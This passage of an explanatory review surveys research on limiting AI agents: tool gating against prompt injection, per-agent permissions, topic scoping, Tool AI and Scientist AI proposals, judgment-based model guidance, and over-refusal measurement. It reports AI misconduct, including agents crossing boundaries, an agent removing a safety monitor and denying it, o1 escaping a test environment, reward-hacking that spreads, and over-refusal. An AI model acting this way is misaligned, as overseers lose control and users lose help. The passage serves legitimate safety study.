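CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance. An operator can leave the agent more latitude by deciding at each step which tools it can see. Iyer and Babu's version, from June 2026, gives every tool a risk level and lists the facts that must be true before the agent may use a risky one. If $F$ is the set of tools that could come next on the planned route to the goal, and $s$ is the set of facts established so far, the agent sees

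$$V = \{\, t \in F : t \text{ is low-risk, or } \alpha_t \subseteq s \,\},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the set of facts that authorise tool $t$. An assistant asked to answer an email would not see the sending tool until the software had confirmed the recipient. If the task is only to summarise the email, the sending tool is never on the route, so it never appears.

The software scores each route as the number of steps plus $\lambda$ times the total risk, and picks the route with the lowest score. A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. Suppose a task has a one-step shortcut that uses a high-risk tool and a safe four-step route that uses only low-risk tools. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the software picks the shortcut. If nothing authorises the high-risk tool, the software hides it and the task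 stops. With $\lambda = 2$, the shortcut scores 9, so the software picks the safe route.

In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, the gate blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised risky action at $\lambda = 0.5$ and none of them at $\lambda = 2$. Using $\lambda = 2$, they compared the gate on seven models with a simpler filter that showed only the tools needed next, whatever their risk. Injections caused a dangerous call in 25% of attempts with the simpler filter and in none with the gate. With either one, all seven models completed every task that needed authorisation. The gate used about 17% more tokens, partly because it added confirmation steps.

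The result is less convincing as a comparison between tool restrictions and the agents' own care. All seven models, large and small, made the dangerous call in exactly 25% of attempts, the same as the share of tasks in which the simpler filter showed them the tool. Where possible, the test software also forced the models to pick a tool at every turn, so they had little chance to refuse. The experiment confirms that a model can't call a hidden tool, but it provides almost no evidence about how a careful model would behave when it can see the tool.

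The gate also depends on who can establish the facts that authorise an action. If text in an email can mark a recipient as confirmed, an attacker can open the gate, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the defence then fails. Even without an attacker, the required facts can be too easy to establish. In their benchmark, the gate allows an email to be deleted once it has been read, although the delete tool stays hidden unless the task calls for it. An operator would probably want the user to approve deletions.

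### Can an agent learn to prefer weaker tools?

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the agent's judgment directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 examples of good tool choices, then let it practise on simulated tasks. The model earned a reward of 1 if it finished a task with ordinary tools, 0.3 if it tried all of them before any stronger tool but couldn't finish with them, and −1 if it used a stronger tool too early. Small adjustments to the reward discouraged long replies. The rate at which the model used stronger tools too early fell from 65% to 27%, while its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than one point.

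That is a large improvement with little downside, and it shows that developers can train this kind of restraint. But the trained model still chose a more powerful tool than it needed in more than a quarter of tasks. In both the training tasks and the test, ordinary tools failed once and then worked, so the model may have learned to retry after an error more than to weigh how much power a tool has.

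In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and left the choice of tool to the model. They compared this with an instruction to use the fewest permissions necessary and to retry at the same permission level after a failure. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

| What the agent received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
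|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved early use of stronger tools but hardly changed total use. The agent tried more of the ordinary tools, then turned to a stronger one anyway. The instruction helped more than the labels, and the two together worked best. Labels with irrelevant information did not help any model, so the content of the labels mattered.

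Yang and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped little once tools began to fail. The newer figures for Qwen3-8B suggest how both findings can be right. The instruction cut the model's early use of stronger tools from 57% to 30%, but the model still used one at some point in 72% of tasks, about as often as before.

Caution also had a downside. At baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool in only 8% of tasks, but it completed just 20%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three temporary errors, and reported the failure instead of retrying. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32% and lowered its use of stronger tools to 2%. It improved both safety and usefulness, which a restriction alone would not have done.

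Neither team tested a setup where the operator removed the three stronger tools. In that setup, no agent could have misused them, and agents that retry would have lost nothing because the ordinary tools work on the second call. Parkinson and colleagues describe labels as a complement to enforcement, not a substitute for it.

### Who sets the permissions?

Like the cap in the delegation model, a permission protects people only if someone sets it at about the right level. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) shows how much the details matter. In its experiment, a team of agents repaired small computer programs while injected text suggested an extra, harmful change. One agent coordinated the work, and others ran the tests, edited the code and checked the result. All used the same inexpensive model, with 75 runs for each kind of permission.

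| Permissions | Harmful action carried out | Program repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| A separate set for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the harmful changes looked like ordinary programming and weren't on it. A shared set of permissions worked better, but it had to allow everything that any agent on the team needed, so the agent that ran the tests could edit code even though its job never required it. Giving each agent its own set removed that permission. Agents with separate sets still attempted the harmful action in 34 of 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the permissions rather than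 the model's judgment.

The extra time came partly from agents repeating requests the software had refused. The repair rate was the same with shared and separate permissions, and slightly higher with no restrictions.

Before work starts in this system, a model reads only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and sets permissions for the files and commands it predicts the job will need. Ordinary software then freezes those permissions, so nothing the agents read later can widen them. In two of the seven failed repairs, the permissions left out the file that needed fixing. Some permissions were also too broad, such as permission to edit a whole folder when one file would do, which can let a harmful change through.

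Asking the user to approve each exception would correct some of these mistakes. Bouras and colleagues disabled this option in their test, so they have no data on how well it works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Approvals probably become less useful as requests become more frequent, which is a reason to allow routine work without asking and request approval only for serious actions.

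A permission that looks narrow can also be too broad. An operator might let an agent open web pages but not submit forms. In the ScopeBench helpdesk job, however, an agent could change a ticket's owner just by opening a particular web address, so software that counted this as reading would have allowed the change.

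## Can a general model be confined to one job?

Withholding tools limits what a model can do, but a bank's chatbot with no tools can still write poetry, debug code and discuss cancer. *Scoping* means making a general model answer only requests within its assigned job. The best models tested in 2025 could do this reliably from written instructions alone. Deciding where the job ends is harder, because a strict boundary can turn away someone who urgently needs help.

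An assistant for software documentation doesn't need to answer medical questions. Its operator has probably never tested its medical answers and would struggle to defend a bad one. Off-topic conversations also cost money, and in an automated process, a model that does something outside its task can cause errors in later steps.

### Teaching a small model to refuse

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to restrict models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to one job. The simplest was a system prompt that named the job and included an instruction to answer "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The other methods kept this prompt and added training on examples of wanted and unwanted requests.

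*Fine-tuning* trained the model to answer wanted requests correctly and to give the stock refusal to unwanted ones. *Preference learning* trained it on pairs of an answer and a refusal, so that it learned which to favour for each request. The third method, a *probe*, trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether the model should answer, without changing the model itself.

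*Circuit Breakers*, a method that other researchers had developed to stop dangerous replies, changes the internal states themselves. Let $r$ be the model's state on a request before training and $r'$ its state afterward. Training minimises

$$\lVert r - r' \rVert^2 \text{ for wanted requests,} \qquad \max(0, \cos(r, r')) \text{ for unwanted ones.}$$

The first term keeps the model's internal states for wanted requests where they were. The second pushes its states for unwanted requests to right angles with their old direction. The model then can't continue its usual answer and its text becomes incoherent, so an operator would want software that detects this and shows a polite refusal instead.

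The table shows results for Mistral 7B when its job covered six kinds of language task, such as summarising news and continuing dialogues. The unwanted examples in training were all mathematics or programming.

| Method | Wanted requests refused | Mathematics and programming refused | New kinds of unwanted request refused | Quality of wanted answers, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
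| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| Preference learning | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | Not scored |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning produced the best answers and the fewest false refusals, but the model mostly learned to refuse mathematics and programming, and it still answered most other unwanted requests. Fine-tuning did much better when given more varied examples of what to refuse. Circuit Breakers worked better when the examples had little variety and resisted manipulation better, but small changes in the training settings could ruin the results. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning and probes in most cases.

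### Newer models and disguised requests

These models are now old and small. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested stronger ones using only a detailed system prompt. They set up 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and sent each one 3,351 off-topic exam questions. They then had another model disguise the same questions as part of the assistant's job. For example, it might turn a mathematics problem into a puzzle about appointment slots for the medical scheduler. The table shows results in English.

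| Model | Job requests accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

In 2024, Yunis and colleagues found that system prompts were clearly insufficient. A year later, a prompt was enough to make Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse at least 95% of both kinds of question, although the two studies used different tests.

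Weaker models refused more disguised off-topic questions when the software followed each user message with a reminder to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85% of these questions and still accepted 98% of job requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals rose from 37% to 94%, but its acceptance of job requests fell from 97% to 57%, a drop that an operator testing only for off-topic answers would have missed.

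Answering one question it should have refused can also make a model more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one.

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control of its boundaries and may break more important ones. Their test doesn't establish this, though it is possible. A model might answer a biology question because the answer is harmless, and still refuse to reveal a customer's balance. The high acceptance rates cover only easy cases, because the researchers replaced any job request that their three annotators did not all consider in scope.

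Developers can still train small models to stay within a boundary, and newer methods let the operator change that boundary without retraining. In *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026), two copies of one model read the same partly written reply, but only one copy sees the operator's prohibition. Any difference between their predictions for the next token must therefore come from the prohibition. Training focuses on the tokens where the copies differ most, and pushes a smaller model toward the copy that saw the prohibition and away from the other. After this training, models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters obeyed prohibitions in 72% to 85% of test cases and kept 88% to 93% of their usefulness on ordinary requests. The prohibitions covered private data, internal procedures and off-topic subjects, and a third of the test cases used prohibitions absent from the training data.

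### Detecting off-topic requests inside the model

A model processes a request in dozens of layers before it writes anything, and its internal states may already show what the request is about. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) read these states with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature, for example as "terms related to business acquisitions".

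The researchers ran in-scope texts through two Gemma 2 models, removed very common features, and kept the ten strongest of the rest in each layer. They then estimated $p(j \mid i)$, the probability that feature $i$ in one layer leads to feature $j$ in the next. The software scores a new request by averaging $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over its active features, so a request that takes an unusual path through the layers gets a high score. An operator can use this method without off-topic examples or changes to the model.

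The next table shows how many in-scope texts the software would wrongly reject if the operator set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts. The older method compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a copy trained on in-scope texts.

| In scope, and out of scope | New method, 2B model | New method, 9B model | Older method, 2B model | Older method, 9B model |
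|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online discussion posts, and film reviews | 62% | 34% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| One news topic, and three others (average) | 36% | 47% | 73% | 75% |
| Requests about music, books and films, and about weather and restaurants | 15% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| 150 specific kinds of request, and anything else | 83% | 48% | 56% | 64% |

In most of these tests, neither method is accurate enough to use alone. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests are on-topic and the false-rejection rate is 15%, one of the new method's better results. The software would stop 95 of the 100 off-topic requests but also reject about 135 on-topic ones. An operator could accept more off-topic requests in exchange for fewer false rejections, or send doubtful requests to another assistant instead of refusing them.

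Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the 83% to features that are too coarse to separate 150 narrow tasks. Some other errors are hard to blame on the detector. When the scope was business news, the detector let through technology articles about Intel's rising profits and a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway, which many readers would also call business news.

### Switching off part of the model

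A scoped model normally keeps all its knowledge and only refuses out-of-scope requests, so a clever prompt may still extract that knowledge. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) proposes *least-privilege language models*, which make only part of the network's capability available for each request. One component examines the request, a second decides how much capability to allow, and a third enforces that limit while the model runs.

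The third component works on the large grids of numbers, or matrices, that a model uses to transform its internal states. The researchers replace selected matrices with a sum of simpler pieces and use only the first $g$ of them:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i.$$

Each $b_i$ is a column of numbers and each $a_i$ is a row. A lower $g$ leaves fewer computations available, and the operator can raise $g$ again for the next request. The researchers train the model at many values of $g$, because a model trained only at full capability can fail badly when pieces are missing.

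Lowering $g$ hurt a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard bracket-matching problems much more than on easy ones. Rauba and colleagues also found settings that reduced a half-billion-parameter model's exam scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while preserving its scores in other subjects. These models are tiny by current standards, and knowledge in a large model may be harder to isolate. The researchers also warn that users might recover suppressed abilities through persistent prompting or further training.

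If the second component misjudges a request, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal and may never learn that anything was missing. Subjects also overlap, so a cooking assistant without chemistry or biology might be worse at explaining why badly canned beans can cause botulism. One of the rules the researchers tested raises $g$ whenever the model is uncertain. That makes sense for difficult homework, but it could restore the full model for a difficult question about poisons, so a rule meant for safety would also need a maximum $g$.

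### A dinner guest stops breathing

Suppose a cooking assistant has given a user a recipe for chicken with peanut sauce. During dinner the user writes, "My guest has stopped breathing."

If an assistant with a strict scope answers an urgent question with "I can only help with cooking," it follows its instructions exactly, but someone could die. The same reply would score well on OffTopicEval, which draws its off-topic questions from exams that include medicine and gives credit for every refusal.

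A narrowly scoped assistant with an emergency exception could show a fixed message that clinicians have written in advance: "Call your local emergency number now and put the phone on speaker. If your guest does not respond, push hard and fast on the centre of the chest until help arrives." The exception works only if the software recognises the emergency. A search for obvious keywords would miss "He's gone blue and I can't wake him" but could flag "My sourdough has stopped breathing." The operator should make the detector very sensitive, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the baker's time.

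A capable model using its own judgment could give the same instructions and also connect the collapse to the peanut sauce. It might ask whether the guest carries an adrenaline injector, which the fixed message would not mention. But it might also put the instruction to call for help below a paragraph of sympathy, or ask about allergies before anyone has called. With the same freedom, it would answer the next user's questions about chest pain or tax, though its operator has never checked its answers on those subjects.

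The exception seems best here, especially if the model can keep helping with the emergency after the fixed message. The operator also has to put the exception in the right place. If a detector in front of the model rejects the user's message as off-topic, an exception in the system prompt won't help, because the model never receives the message. And a model trained with Circuit Breakers to treat medical requests as unwanted might produce garbled text even with the exception in its prompt.

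Most boundary problems are less dramatic. A user might ask whether chicken is safe after a night on the counter, then mention having eaten some and feeling sick. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for university policies, reports that strict guardrails often refuse valid questions because of an off-topic word. When its software refuses a question, it searches the approved documents for related material and offers rewordings that the user can click. This would be a poor response to an emergency, such as a guest who isn't breathing. The designers have left it to future studies to test whether the rewordings help users.

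### Proposals to build limited systems

Scoping starts with a general model and blocks most of what it can do. Some researchers would rather developers not build certain kinds of system at all. Their proposals address much larger dangers than off-topic answers, including people losing control of AI altogether. So far, these proposals rest on argument, with little direct testing.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues against combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system, and calls the alternative *Tool AI*. The chapter "Engineering the future" gives examples of systems with only one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo. Aguirre argues that systems with two would need careful management, and that developers should not build systems that have all three at or above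 the level of top human experts. He compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and does not claim that they are harmless.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. He says medical researchers with powerful tools could still make great progress, though he accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He also argues for erring on the side of waiting, because people can build a more powerful system later but may not be able to recover from losing control of one. This argument is strong if the danger is as large as he believes, but people who are seriously ill now may not live to benefit from the later system.

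His proposal also depends on how advanced Tool AI becomes. He judged it manageable as long as it stayed close to the leading systems of early 2025. Models have since become much more capable and autonomous, so some current products may already be past that point.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning ways to affect the world. The group, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, would instead limit the last two and let intelligence grow. Their design, *Scientist AI*, is therefore meant to be both general and highly intelligent.

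LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system whose core is a Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In one example, it gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training data separates established facts from records of what people have said. The claim "I must not be switched off" would appear only as something that somebody wrote, so the Predictor would have to explain it rather than imitate it.

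An accurate predictor might still try to influence events. For example, a Brazilian footballer could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true. To remove this incentive, LawZero would score the Predictor's answers only against a fixed set of data, so that the training signal never depends on the effects of those answers.

An honest answer can also help someone do harm, so a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare answering with staying silent. It withholds the answer if

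$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{answer}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{silence}) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the guardrail finds a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software returns "noprediction".

Few guardrails account for the harm of withholding an answer. If the designers list a preventable death as a harm, this guardrail should release an answer about chest compressions, because withholding it makes the guest's death more likely. However, the guardrail can only release or withhold answers to questions someone has asked. A frightened host would have to think of the right question, unless another program asked it for them.

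LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. In July 2026, it accepted computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale, so the large tests are still at an early stage.

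### Would agents win anyway?

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known objection before either proposal appeared. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that people will choose agents because agents do more for them. A driver would rather have a car that drives itself than excellent directions from a navigation app. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the work down. If human review takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

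He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. An agent can also just answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This last step assumes that the agent knows when to do nothing and wants what its user wants. Without a cap, the biased manager in the delegation model could still make every decision that a cap would permit, but the owner was often better off with the cap. The agents in ScopeBench often crossed stated boundaries. Gwern's argument is mainly about what an agent could achieve, and much less about how much harm it would do in the process.

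His economic argument is harder to answer, because a company may profit from an agent while other people bear the risk. Aguirre largely accepts that competition pushes companies toward agents, and would use law to change the incentives. Governments would cap the computing power developers may use to train and run AI. Developers who combined all three dangerous properties would be strictly liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Governments would still have to agree to do so while each suspects the others of racing ahead.

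Developers may also create agents unintentionally. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. LawZero shares this worry about ordinary training, so it wants a different method, not just a model with fewer tools.

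LawZero can also avoid competing with agents directly. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. A company could then keep its agent and let the Predictor block actions that seem too dangerous. This is much easier to sell than a replacement for agents, but it gives up part of the original idea, since the agent would still have goals and ways to pursue them. Safety would depend on whether the Predictor could recognise harmful plans from a system that may be very good at disguising them.

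## Does improving judgment work better than adding limits?

Even a limit such as LawZero's guardrail depends on good judgment. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models to rely more on judgment, while keeping a few firm rules. No published experiment appears to have put equal effort into better judgment and tighter limits and then compared the harm that remained. The partial evidence suggests that training can make a model safer and more helpful at once, and that guardrails help most when the model behind them is weak. It also shows that good models still occasionally get easy questions wrong, which is a reason not to rely on judgment alone when one mistake could be disastrous.

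### Anthropic's case for judgment

One reason Askell and colleagues give for preferring judgment is that Claude is highly capable, and people trust experienced professionals to use their judgment instead of following a rigid checklist. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to write any sensible rule itself and to spot cases the rule's author missed.

The second reason concerns training. Askell and colleagues think that good judgment plus a few well-understood rules carries over to new situations better than rules imposed without explanation. They say that even narrow training often changes a model's broader understanding of what it is, which is why they worry about a model that always recommends professional help on emotional topics.

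Suppose a woman who already has a therapist asks for help shortening the eulogy for her mother's funeral tomorrow. If the assistant replies "Please consider speaking to a mental health professional," she learns nothing new and still has a eulogy that is too long. A model trained on thousands of replies like this might learn to mention therapists whenever someone is sad, which would be clumsy but mostly harmless. It might instead learn to protect itself from blame, and then hide its own mistakes when it writes software. Both lessons fit the training examples equally well, so the developer can't tell from them which one the model has learned.

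Anthropic still keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very severe, where judgment may not be robust, or where manipulation is likely to be attempted. The risk of manipulation can justify a rule even for a model with excellent judgment. If each invented story has a 0.1% chance of persuading the model to help make a nerve agent, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent stories has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that no story can change would make these attempts pointless, provided the model follows it.

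The constitution also limits Claude's judgment about human oversight, where Anthropic considers limits most important. Claude should not undermine people's ability to stop or correct it, even if it is confident that doing so would be right. Because training is imperfect, a model could end up with harmful values, and it might refuse correction if it used those values to decide. In Valentine's interview *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026), Amanda Askell likewise said that the document should help Claude use good judgment in difficult cases and that models need to be very responsive to human oversight at present.

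Anthropic does not seem to have replaced the January text. The version by Askell and colleagues on its website in late November 2026 had the same preface, apart from small copy-edits.

### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

OpenAI moved in a similar direction on October 29, 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. The new version also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Constantin's *OpenAI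 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec removed few limits on dangerous behaviour. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users much the same. OpenAI may have lost little by dropping style rules, since the model in the career-coaching trial largely ignored instructions about its manner.

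Mowshowitz disagrees that everything OpenAI dropped was style. The old text had whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and he thinks these should have become more prominent. In his view, OpenAI's document still consists of principles for action, while Anthropic's emphasises character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. This matters for a strategy based on judgment, because a model learns little about hard cases from easy ones.

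The Spec also addresses one way better judgment can go wrong, in which a model decides for itself what a person "really" wants. If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision not to send it. A tighter limit, such as refusing to send angry emails, would prevent some regrets but also block a tenant's justified complaint about a broken boiler.

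OpenAI also added some firm rules. Models must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. They should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. However, OpenAI moved its general principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can override.

A published document is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Constantin, the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

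### Does a narrow lesson spread?

Narrow training can change a model far outside the subject it covers, at least when the training data is harmful. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026), Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reads images and text, on 1,500 examples. In each example, someone asked a leading question about a photograph of a face and the reply was a racist stereotype.

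They then tested the model on ordinary photographs and general questions unrelated to the training. For each question, an AI judge scored three replies from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst score. On the photographs, the score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after. On questions without images, it reached 41.2. Keeping the worst score overstates the misalignment a typical user would see, but the average of the three followed the same pattern as the researchers varied the training.

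Gulati and Raval also varied how many of the model's adjustable numbers the training could change. When it could change the fewest, the model scored only 1.2 on text questions, about what they would expect from an untrained model, but already scored 39.1 on photographs. A developer who tested only text would have missed the damage. Mixing in harmless examples did not prevent it, as the score on photographs was again 39.1 when 10% of the examples were harmful and 90% were harmless. The two photograph results match to the second decimal place, including their margins of error, so one of them could be a copying mistake.

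This supports one step in Anthropic's argument, that a model can draw a broad lesson from narrow examples. It does not show that a harmless rule can teach a harmful trait, because all the training that caused damage included racist answers. Gulati and Raval's one test of entirely harmless narrow training had the opposite effect. They trained the damaged model on about 2,000 safe conversations from an unrelated area, and its score fell from 70.7 to 40.8. They did not give the same training to an undamaged model, which would have been closer to Anthropic's example.

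Gulati and Raval cite earlier work in which even fine-tuning on benign data weakened models' safety training. A model weakened this way refuses fewer harmful requests, whereas the worry about the eulogy is that a model has learned to put its own protection before the user's needs.

### The same behaviour for a different reason

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from experiments in which models learned the same bad behaviour in two different contexts. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. The researchers also trained a copy on insecure code that users had openly requested for a computer security class, so writing it was helpful instead of deceptive. That copy did not become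 broadly misaligned.

Anthropic researchers found something similar in November 2025. Learning to cheat on programming tasks made models behave badly in other ways. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable in that setting, the models still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour did not spread.

These experiments suggest that a model can learn from the apparent reason for a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, which fits Anthropic's preference for explaining its rules. If a model is told to recommend a therapist because the user has described symptoms that need treatment, it has less reason to infer that the aim is to avoid blame. But both experiments changed the context of harmful acts, and neither compared an explained rule with an unexplained one. Including a good reason in the prompt also doesn't ensure that the model understands it.

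In 2023, Anthropic compared general and specific principles more directly. It trained assistants using a model's own feedback, based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it to become harmless assistants with no stated interest in power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. This is some evidence that broad guidance can replace part, but not all, of a long rulebook.

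Researchers could test the professional-help claim fairly simply by training three copies of a model. They would train the first always to recommend a professional, the second on the same replies with an explanation of when and why they help, and the third on replies that recommend a professional only when it serves the person. They could then check whether the first copy is more likely than the others to conceal a coding error or withhold a warning that would embarrass its developer. The audit of 41 models found that the habit of recommending a professional is common, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a model more self-protective elsewhere.

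### Measuring over-refusal

*Over-refusal* means declining a request that was safe to answer, often because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a badly trained model may refuse to explain how to "kill a process", which means stopping a program, because of the word "kill". A developer can make almost any model look safer by training it to refuse more, so a safety score means little without a measure of over-refusal.

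Some models have nearly stopped refusing simple, safe questions that sound unsafe. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex on a sample of such questions from the XSTest benchmark. Without added guardrails, neither model refused any of them.

Haiku 4.5 did much worse on harmless tasks that involve tools, refusing 78% of them in the first set and 42% in the second. These figures overstate its caution, because the researchers described the tools in text without connecting them, and many of the "refusals" were accurate statements that the model could not run tools. A user with working tools might never see those replies.

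How researchers count refusals can also change the result. Khan and colleagues first used software that looked for typical refusal phrases at the start of a reply. Its labels matched an AI judge's hardly more often than expected by chance, so they had a judge read every reply instead. With this method, Haiku 4.5 refused 28% of 75 new harmless requests and GPT-5.3-Codex refused 13%. In the previous round, the phrase detector had found no refusals by GPT-5.3-Codex. The requests differed between rounds, so the change of method may not explain the whole increase.

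### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced *safe-completion training*, which was meant to reduce over-refusal without making models less safe. Earlier training had taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. The new method is based on whether the answer is safe, and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety policy.

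The difference matters most for *dual-use* requests, which can serve good or bad purposes. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. They could be cleaning a bathroom or planning to hurt someone, and the model usually can't tell. A model trained to either comply or refuse has to guess which, while one trained on safe completions can name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do if someone breathes the fumes, but leave out how to produce the most gas.

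During training, OpenAI multiplied a score for helpfulness, $h$, by a score for safety, $s$:

$$r = h \times s.$$

The helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, so a reply that scores zero on either gets no reward. In an example with invented scores, full instructions for producing the gas might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, which also gives 0.1. The list of combinations to avoid might get 0.9 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.9.

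OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with its earlier model o3, which did not. It also ran controlled experiments that separated the effect of this training from GPT-5's greater general capability. In both comparisons, the training improved safety, particularly on dual-use requests, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models substantially more helpful. OpenAI evaluated its own method, and its tests could not measure very rare disasters.

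A topic ban could not have produced this result, since it removes the warning about fumes along with the recipe. But OpenAI still set limits through a safety policy that defined what counted as unsafe, and the model learned to give help that the policy allowed. Judging each answer separately can also miss a dangerous project that an attacker has divided into ten questions, each with an acceptable answer. To catch this, the model would need to notice what the answers make possible together.

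### Adding guardrails to six models

Most operators can't retrain the model they use, so their realistic choice is often between a better model and more limits around the one they have. Khan and colleagues at Intel tested limits that such an operator could add. Their software searches each request for suspicious words and phrases, then adds safety guidance to the model's instructions. It also puts text from outside sources between tags and tells the model to treat it as data, which is called *spotlighting*. If a risky request still gets a detailed answer, the software can replace that answer with a refusal.

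The researchers tested six models on 225 attacks, including harmful requests, attempts to manipulate the model and instructions hidden in documents. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply or followed a hidden instruction.

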